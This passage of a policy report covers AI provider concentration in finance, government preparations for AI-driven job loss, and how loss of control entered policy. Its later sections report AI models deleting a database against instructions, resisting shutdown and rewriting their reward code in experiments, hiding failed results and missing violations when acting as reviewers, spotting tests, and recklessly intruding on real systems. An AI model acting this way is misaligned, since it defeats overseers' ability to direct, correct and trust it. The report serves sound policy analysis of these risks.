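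The EU has designated more companies. In November 2025, its financial regulators named 19 technology firms as critical under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). A year later, European Central Bank researchers were still calling for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

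The Bank of England's warnings became more specific during 2026. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank considered three scenarios for AI and cyberattacks. Even in the best one, banks might come to rely on a handful of frontier AI companies to find and repair weaknesses in their software, which would create a new form of concentration. A fault at one of these companies could then leave a bank without its defences. The November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that advances in frontier AI were deepening the connections between firms through common technologies and providers.

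The Bank is also running simulations of AI agents managing investment portfolios to find out when they might all buy or sell together. On the five-stage scale, British regulators have reached the legal-duty stage for dependence on cloud companies, but they are mostly still at the monitoring stage for dependence on AI models.

### Public computers and national models

A government that doesn't want to depend on foreign AI companies can pay for alternatives. Britain has promised £1 billion for AI infrastructure, and the EU hopes to raise €200 billion of investment through its InvestAI programme, according to Privacy International. Some public institutions have also built models. In September 2025, Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus. Its weights are published, so anyone can run it and no foreign company can withdraw it or change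 its terms.

A public model reduces dependence only if people use it, and they may not if commercial models are much better. Public money can also strengthen the companies that already dominate. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus and Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol, both use Nvidia chips. The same problem affects software. According to Privacy International, Consult, a tool the British government built to sort responses to public consultations, runs on an OpenAI model.

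The trade body techUK, whose members include large technology suppliers, argues that financial firms can control their technology without owning it. Wraight reports its view that capability, control and choice matter more than ownership. Its members would benefit if governments agreed, but the argument has some force. During an outage, a tested backup and a contract that lets a bank move its data would help more than a national model the bank had never installed. Choice gives less protection against errors that the alternatives may share.

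Public computing has an uncertain effect on political power. It gives researchers and smaller companies access to a scarce resource, but it also gives the state direct control of more AI capacity. People who fear that governments will misuse their power would want independent control over who can use the machines and for what.

### Would more suppliers be safer?

Concentration may decline without much help from governments. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed models. The cost of running models has also fallen considerably. A supplier can't charge much for a model if customers can run one that is nearly as good themselves. This is a good reason to worry less about market power, at least over customers who don't need the latest model.

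It is less reassuring about the other problems. All copies of an open-weight model have the same flaws, and each operator must install corrections separately, whereas a company that hosts its own model can correct it once for everyone. The safeguards on open-weight models are also often easy to remove, which helps criminals as well as small businesses. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal to a government planning a cyberattack, even if it hardly matters to someone drafting letters.

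Having only a few developers can make supervision easier, just as having few plants helped nuclear regulators. The Treasury could gather evidence on four cloud companies in a way that it couldn't on thousands. If competition policy produced dozens of frontier developers, a safety agency would have more laboratories to inspect, and each developer might feel more pressure to release models early.

A regulator may not dare to suspend a model that most of the country's banks rely on, however closely it supervises the developer. The threat of suspension is credible only if the banks can manage without the model. Regulators could require banks to keep a fallback for their most important AI systems, such as another model, simpler software or trained staff, and to practise switching to it. Staff and simpler software would be slower, but less likely than another model to repeat the original model's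 mistakes.

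## What have governments prepared for mass job loss?

Governments have prepared for mass job loss mainly by training workers and collecting data. They have done much less to decide who would pay people whose jobs disappear, or when the payments would start. This is partly excusable because studies from 2026 don't show a collapse in total employment, though they suggest that young people are struggling to get hired in occupations where AI can do much of the work.

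### The early forecasts

Much of the modern debate began with *The Future of Employment* (2013), which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine features of each job, such as how much originality or persuasion it required, and applied the model to 702 occupations. They classed an occupation as high risk if the model gave it more than a 70% chance of being automatable.

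Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) that 9% of jobs were at high risk. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and kept the 70% threshold, but used a survey in which workers described their own tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, which put every clerk in the high-risk group. In the survey, about three-quarters of these clerks did work that involved teamwork or face-to-face contact, both of which computers handled badly. Far fewer workers count as high-risk when a study accounts for such differences between people with the same job title.

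Both figures describe what machines could technically do. They don't forecast unemployment, which also depends on how much customers buy. Suppose AI lets each worker at a firm produce 25% more. If sales rise by 10%, the firm needs only 88% of its staff (1.10 / 1.25), but if sales rise by 30%, it has to hire. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's economics department (DG Trésor), describes the same two opposing effects and concludes that empirical studies cannot yet determine which is larger.

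The Obama White House cited both the 47% and 9% estimates in December 2016, and recommended more education and training along with better support for people between jobs. The national strategies that followed concentrated on training. In the comparison of 31 strategies from 2017 to 2021, all covered education, training and attracting talent. A ministry can pay for courses without knowing whether 9% or 47% of jobs are at risk, but it would need a much better estimate to set aside money for unemployment benefits.

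The early forecasts were also a doubtful guide to which jobs to train people for. Frey and Osborne treated creative and social skills as barriers to automation, but a French ranking described in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* now lists translators and journalists among the occupations most exposed to generative AI.

### What the 2026 data show

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and divides them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the rest. Relative to the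 rest, employment of young workers in the exposed occupations fell by about 19%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, but two of their results point towards AI. The gap widened from 15% to 19% in about a year, long after interest rates had peaked, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Education is the main complication. Young workers' employment did about 18 percentage points worse in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. After the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference was 9 points, with a standard error of about 5, so it might be due to chance.

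That result may mean that graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. In the second case, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which has relatively many big firms and exposed jobs.

France shows a similar pattern. Researchers from the central bank and the business school HEC examined more than 1,500 occupations, using official hiring and departure records up to March 2026. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. That came to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the exposed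 occupations. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was smaller for older workers.

Fewer people were also leaving, so this does not amount to 75,000 lost jobs. Le Monde Informatique reports that endings of permanent contracts for the same age group fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. *Generative AI*, Banque de France's October post summarising the study, adds that firms reporting heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

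Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The national strategy had asked the agency to measure AI's effects on jobs, and it used its labour force survey from 2006 to August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could replace people. If AI were the main cause of the decline, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs.

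Hiring in coding-heavy occupations fell more, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many during the pandemic. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the Canadian researchers, also mentions American tariffs and changes in immigration. The study's age group is wider than the American one and includes many teenagers in casual jobs, which might hide an effect on new graduates. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations were having more trouble finding work than others. But it was explaining a rise in risk since 2019, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first three of those years.

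The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) says the report found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict (about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would also have had to add to return to the old trend, so the total depends on whether that trend would have continued without AI. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

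Together, the American and French studies make it likely that something is shutting young people out of occupations exposed to AI, and AI is plausibly part of the cause. But none of the four studies can show how many jobs AI has removed.

### How a firm can shrink without a layoff

In both the American and the French data, the change shows up in hiring rather than dismissals. The white-collar report says that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". This affects which policies can work.

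If a firm with 100 employees hires nobody, and 10% of its staff leave each year to retire or take other jobs, it will have 90 people after one year, 81 after two and about 73 after three (100 × 0.9³). It will have lost more than a quarter of its staff without dismissing anyone. If it had made those 27 people redundant at once, British law would have required it to notify the government, as it does for 20 or more redundancies at one workplace within 90 days. A hiring freeze requires no such notice. The American law on layoff notices would cover neither case, since it usually applies only when at least 50 people, making up at least a third of a site's staff, lose their jobs.

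To stay at 100 employees, the firm would have hired 30 people over the three years. Nobody knows who they would have been. They receive no notice or severance pay, and those just out of education often can't claim unemployment insurance because they have no work record. Measures designed for a factory closure therefore don't reach them.

| Measure | Example | Stage in 2026 | Does it reach someone who was never hired? |
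|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring unit | Britain's AI and the Future of Work Unit | Set up | It can detect the problem if it tracks hiring |
| Training | Britain's programme for 10 million workers | Under way | Only if it is open to people without a job |
| Duty to report AI-related job cuts | A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner | Proposed | It would count some unfilled posts |
| Wage insurance | US scheme for workers displaced by trade | Closed to new groups since 2022 | No |
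| Tax on automation or AI use | South Korea's cut in tax relief for automation | Adopted in 2017; taxes on AI use are proposals | Only if the government spends the revenue on them |
| Income guarantee | A privately run American experiment | Tested | Yes |
| Trigger rule | US extended unemployment benefits | In force, but not specific to AI | Usually not |

### Monitoring

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published on 28 January, acknowledges that the evidence doesn't yet answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. The government set up the AI and the Future of Work Unit partly to fill this gap, with better access to data and a panel of experts from business and trade unions. The AI Security Institute, which has worked alongside the unit, describes in *AI and the future of work* a pilot study of how much AI raises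 people's productivity on common workplace tasks. Such a study helps, but it doesn't show whether a more productive firm will sell more or employ fewer people.

One of the UK government's five scenarios for 2030 combines rapid AI progress and strong growth with widespread labour displacement, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. But when a member of Parliament asked about AI's effect on employment, the employment minister, Diana Johnson, replied that the Department for Work and Pensions had made "no current assessment". She added that the government was monitoring data and planning for a range of plausible outcomes, PoliticsHome reports.

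The United States has similar plans. The 2025 AI Action Plan told the Department of Labor to create an AI Workforce Research Hub, which would analyse AI's effects repeatedly and prepare scenarios for different levels of disruption. In April 2026, the social affairs committee of France's National Assembly questioned economists and a forecaster from the unemployment insurance agency. The hearing is recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2026), and its title was a question about whether anyone could anticipate AI's effects on jobs at all.

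Critics can fairly say that a monitoring unit does not replace lost jobs and lets ministers claim to be acting while they wait. Defenders can answer that a badly designed benefit would cost far more than the unit. The British unit is also meant to advise ministers on when new policies are needed, though they can ignore its advice.

### Training

Governments still put most of their effort into training. Britain aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, nearly a third of its workforce, including at least 2 million employees of small and medium-sized businesses. The UK government calls this the largest targeted training programme since the Open University. The American action plan proposes rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

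The payroll study gives a reason to doubt that courses will be enough. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may substitute best for knowledge that people can write down and teach, and complement what workers learn through practice. Short courses mostly teach the first kind of knowledge. They may also train people for entry-level jobs that employers no longer offer.

Much of the British programme, however, helps people who already have jobs to use AI. That could be useful, because employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their work. But this is only a correlation, and a course might not change whether people use AI to assist their work or to automate it. For people who can't get a first job, paid apprenticeships look more promising than courses because they provide the experience people miss out on when employers stop hiring.

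### Reporting AI-related job cuts

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI. They would also have to report hiring and retraining due to AI, and jobs they had left unfilled because of it. Counting unfilled jobs would bring the firm with 73 employees into the figures.

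A company may not know why it needs fewer people, or may not want to admit the reason. In March 2025, New York State added a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if automation had contributed, and none ticked it in the first few months. Conversely, DG Trésor notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies that have other causes, perhaps because investors would rather hear about new technology than weak sales.

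One solution is to ask companies to report hires, departures and headcount by occupation and age group, rather than the reasons for their decisions. Statisticians could then compare jobs exposed to AI with other jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this kind of comparison without asking employers to explain themselves. It wouldn't prove that AI caused any difference, but companies would find it harder to distort the results.

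### Wage insurance and income guarantees

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a new one at lower pay. The United States has run such a scheme for workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000, as long as the new job paid no more than $50,000. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. The government stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, when the legal authority for the wider programme lapsed.

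Some economists worry that wage insurance payments subsidise bad jobs or let employers offer less. But in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that workers eligible for the American scheme returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years than similar workers who were slightly too young to qualify. A version for workers displaced by AI could drop the requirement to prove why the job disappeared, which would make it easier to run but more expensive. It would not help graduates who have no previous wage to insure, and keeping the American scheme's minimum age would exclude the workers whose employment has fallen most.

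An income guarantee avoids that problem because it pays people whether or not they have ever worked. In one American experiment, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that the larger payments reduced employment by about 2 percentage points and working time by 1.3 hours a week. Both effects are modest, and working less would matter little if the problem were a shortage of jobs. Cost is a bigger obstacle, because paying $12,000 a year to about 260 million American adults would require roughly $3.1 trillion before any savings on other benefits, a little under half of current federal spending.

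Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, objects to making cash the priority. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to aim for full employment and to use the revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as care, education and public services. Such jobs would help people who were never hired, and a tight labour market gives workers more bargaining power than a benefit does. But creating useful jobs takes time, and a former software developer may not want to become a carer. A government could give people cash in the meantime.

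### Taxes on automation and AI use

One proposal for funding these measures is to tax automation. South Korea took a small step in 2017 by reducing the tax relief that companies could claim for investing in automation. In October 2025, a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff proposed a "robot tax" on large corporations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI companies might pay about 3% of the revenue from their models.

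Critics usually object that a robot tax punishes investment that makes a country richer, and that no official can tell which software replaces workers and which helps them. The best reply is in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), where Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo calculated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. Companies may therefore automate work that people could do as cheaply, just to lower their tax bill. Governments could narrow the gap, for instance by cutting payroll taxes, without having to define a robot.

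A small tax on AI use would raise money without changing many decisions. Suppose a company pays $2,000 a year for an AI service that does the work of an employee who costs $50,000. A 3% tax adds $60. The company would still choose the AI, so workers would benefit only from what the government did with the money.

### Payments that start automatically

Governments could also fix in advance the level of unemployment at which extra support begins. The United States already does this with extended benefits for people who have used up their normal unemployment insurance. Under the standard test, a state's workers can get these benefits when the unemployment rate among insured workers there reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than at the same time of year in the previous two years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler rule, under which the government would send payments to households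 once the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year.

Both rules suit a sudden recession better than a long hiring freeze. In the ADP data, workers aged 22 to 25 were less than 10% of the total, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers is at most 0.6% of all jobs, spread over more than three and a half years. Even if every missing worker had become unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.2 points a year, well short of Sahm's half-point threshold. The effect would be smaller in practice because some of them will have stayed in education or taken other work.

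A trigger based on the hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI would react sooner. It would also give more false alarms, because tariffs or high interest rates can reduce hiring too. How much false alarms matter depends on the policy being triggered. A tax on AI companies would be hard to justify if tariffs had caused the fall in hiring. Wage subsidies for first jobs would help unemployed graduates in either case, so a government could offer them without waiting for economists to agree on whether AI was the cause.

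## How did loss of control enter government policy, and what evidence supports it?

Unlike unemployment, loss of control has no official statistic, and the documents that warn about it define it differently. Even so, officials have come to take it much more seriously. Britain's 2021 AI strategy gave it a short passage, and in November 2026 the prime minister called for urgent international agreement on it. Researchers have seen models deceive people and resist shutdown in experiments, and several models have intruded on real computer systems. Whether any of this could grow into a lasting loss of control remains a matter of judgement.

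### One phrase, several meanings

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* explains that the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described a passive and an active kind of loss of control. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because their competitors are doing the same, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. For example, a benefits agency might let software decide claims and stop training caseworkers, until nobody there can tell whether a refusal is right. In the active kind, an AI system works against oversight, for example by copying itself to another server so that its operators can't switch it off.

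The two kinds need different remedies. The agency could protect itself by keeping some caseworkers who can do the job without software, but those caseworkers would not help against a model hidden on someone else's server.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead classified cases by how much damage they do and how hard they are to stop. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 contained enough detail for the researchers to estimate a cost in dollars. They then proposed three degrees:

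- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to stop. In a real case, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. In one fictional scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people take the systems offline.
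- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would.

Stix and colleagues set the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they took from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none fell below the line. From this, they infer that "loss of control" shouldn't cover deviations.

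That inference is shaky. People who write scenarios about AI disasters have little reason to describe a $10,000 mistake, so the absence of such mistakes is better explained by the genre than by the concept. The researchers also used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so their chart can't distinguish an accident that ends within an hour from an equally expensive one that lasts for years.

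The deleted database is still a good test of a definition of loss of control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers the database incident, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes the incident, because the user could stop the agent. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters intended the literal reading, because the code treats loss of control as a risk with a significant impact on the whole EU market.

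| Event | EU code, read literally | *International AI Safety Report* | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a company's database | Loss of control | Not loss of control | Deviation |
| An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure | Loss of control | Loss of control | Bounded |
| An AI system causes human extinction | Loss of control | Loss of control | Strict |
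| A benefits agency can no longer check its own software | Unclear, since it could still switch the software off | Passive loss of control, if there is no way back | Outside the study |

Two ministers could both promise to prevent "loss of control" and mean very different things, because the phrase can refer to incidents that happen every week or to events that might not occur until it is too late to act. Definitions from other industries offer little help. In aviation the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean that someone has mislaid a radioactive source.

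### From a passage in a strategy to the G20

Britain's *National AI Strategy* (2021) stated that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning very capable AI whose goals don't match what people intend. Under the strategy, the Office for AI, which was the government's AI policy unit at the time, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks. The strategy was published more than a year before ChatGPT came out and imposed no requirements on companies.

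The subject became much more prominent in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The Center for AI Safety then gathered signatures for a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that warning to the European Parliament in September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

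In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that substantial risks might arise from "unintended issues of control" and that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They left "control" undefined, which probably made it easier for them all to sign.

China then included the risk in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), which came from the national technical committee that drafts cybersecurity standards. The framework includes the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The committee's revised version of September 2025 added the prevention of loss of control to the guiding principles. Neither version is a law, so no authority can fine a company just for departing from the framework. It could have legal effects later, because the same committee writes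 standards that Chinese regulators use when they apply binding rules.

In the United States, President Donald Trump's description of AI's dangers changed more during the autumn of 2026 than his view of regulation did. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

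Some American officials are more worried. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey, published in September, in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department, so the survey does not represent the government as a whole.

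"Dozens" also doesn't show what share of respondents were worried. Sixty officials would be a majority of 100 respondents but a small minority of 1,000, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. The result is good evidence that the concern exists inside the US government, but it doesn't reliably show how common it is. The answers also depend heavily on how respondents understood the question, since anyone who counted an AI system deleting a database as loss of control could have answered 100%.

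### The AI Security Institute's letter

The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave a more specific warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November. They are concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

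The argument starts from the fact that AI companies already use their models to develop the next ones. As they hand over more of that work, progress could speed up, leaving people less time to examine each model and less able to follow what it does. Today's safety techniques might then fail on more capable models. This process starts as passive loss of control, since companies choose to delegate the work, but it could become active if one of the new systems resisted correction.

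Solid evidence supports the first step. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two figures from the letter. Anthropic's AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. These figures show how much work the companies delegate, but not how well people can still check it.

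The institute also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that this length had been doubling every eight months, but by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. An eight-month doubling time means the length grows about 2.8-fold in a year, compared with about 5.3-fold for a five-month doubling time. The strongest models released since then are improving faster still. A mistake early in a long task has more time to do damage before anyone looks, though a model that can work for longer isn't necessarily harder to direct.

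The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra bear more directly on control. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers and missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed. The share rose to 51% when the testers also showed it the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This weakens the hope that AI systems will supervise one another once people can't keep up.

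In their central judgement, De Zoete and Burnikell "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, which leaves open the possibility that the techniques will work.

Burnham read the hedged sentence to a parliamentary committee the next day, but when speaking for himself he said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

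### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham wants governments to agree on four guardrails, which appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
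- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, which includes keeping it away from people who would misuse it.

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the guardrail on human control will be met. De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. But developers could immediately start reporting incidents and giving independent testers access. The guardrail about being a force for good is so broad that it would be hard to show anyone had broken it.

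For now, all four are requests. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Twelve days earlier, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British law. Britain is monitoring loss of control more closely than most countries, but on the five-stage scale it has not yet reached a legal duty.

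Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but he accepts that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit that November. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December 2026, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Because Trump opposes robust regulation, shared methods for testing models look more attainable than binding limits.

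The prime minister also linked his warning to a cyberattack, apparently aided by AI tools, that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. More AI-assisted attacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. These attacks are serious, but they are evidence of misuse rather than loss of control, because an AI tool that breaks into a ministry on command is still under the attacker's control. A government could stop many such attacks with better defences, without learning how to correct a model that resists its developer.

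### What 19 studies found

The most systematic review of the evidence is *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, from October 2026. Risto Uuk and five co-authors examined 19 studies of eight properties that earlier writers had linked to loss of control. They excluded passive loss of control and covered only the active kind, in which a system seeks power and resists correction. The numbers below add up to 25 because some studies tested more than one property.

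| Property | What it means | Studies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and pursuing goals without step-by-step instructions | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the training but goes wrong elsewhere | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
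| Reward hacking | Scoring well in a way that the designers did not intend | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs in order to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Three of the researchers scored each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether an experiment measures the property it is supposed to measure. Content validity is whether it covers the whole property. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", as decided by majority vote.

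A study's evidence counted as speculative if it received even one "insufficient" score. With two or three "reasonable" scores, it counted as highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found against the property. All other evidence counted as weak, whether for or against the property. Only one result received a "highly" rating, and it was evidence against situational awareness.

One experiment on self-preservation shows why so many scores were cautious. Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 major models into fictional crises where someone was about to shut them down, and some took harmful action to prevent it. But the scenarios left harmful action as the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal. A model that took it may have been solving the problem it was given or playing the role the story seemed to call for, and neither would show a drive for self-preservation.

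Denison and colleagues (2024) studied reward hacking by training models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate the behaviour. This evidence is limited because nobody knows whether ordinary training would produce the same behaviour.

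The researchers rated loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". The rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. A large and careful study could give strong evidence that a risk is one in a million, while a likely disaster might have only weak evidence behind it because nobody had found a good way to test for it.

The researchers also declined to combine the eight verdicts into one estimate, because nobody knows how the properties interact. Suppose loss of control required all eight, and each had a 50% chance of appearing in some future model. The chance of getting all eight would be about 0.4% (0.5⁸) if they appeared independently, but 50% if they always appeared together. Evidence about each property separately would be consistent with either figure.

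Bias in the researchers' choices doesn't seem to explain the verdict. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, and the review favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results. Both would push towards a stronger verdict than the researchers reached. But the scoring depends on judgement. The researchers estimated that a stricter reader would call most of the properties speculative, while a more generous one would rate agency and strategic deception highly plausible.

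A bigger problem is that the review covers systems available only up to mid-2025, so its one negative verdict may already be out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra identified its situation as a possible test in 85% of the AI Security Institute's runs. Recognizing tests is only one part of situational awareness, and if the model did the same equally often in ordinary use, the result would be weak evidence that it can recognize them. But the result still makes experiments harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it identifies a possible test than it would elsewhere.

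Some of the evidence can never be very realistic, because researchers would have to let a model try to escape and survive on the open internet to find out whether it would.

### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, several models reached real systems by accident. Anthropic's Claude models accounted for four break-ins. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their own models also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AI agents had "broken out of test environments". That phrase slightly overstates Anthropic's four cases, because the test environment was already connected to the internet.

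The instructions gave the Claude models some reason to think that their targets weren't real, but the models also saw evidence that they were. Anthropic concluded in September that the models had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it classed the behaviour as misaligned. It found no sign in the four cases that the models had tried to conceal what they were doing. They acted dangerously while carrying out their assigned tasks, without rebelling against the people who set them.

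Because the intrusions affected real organisations, these incidents partly answer the complaint that worrying behaviour appears only in artificial experiments. But they are not evidence that a model wanted to escape, resisted being switched off or could have survived on its own. They were deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale. The EU code's wording, taken literally, would probably cover them, but the *International AI Safety Report*'s would not.

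The incidents had two causes, the models' recklessness and an internet connection that the testers had not meant to provide. Nobody knows how to reliably remove the recklessness, but ordinary engineering can prevent unintended connections. Stix and colleagues recommend concentrating on causes that can be fixed this way. They want developers and users to decide where an AI system may operate, which tools and connections it has, and how it may use them, granting only what the task requires.

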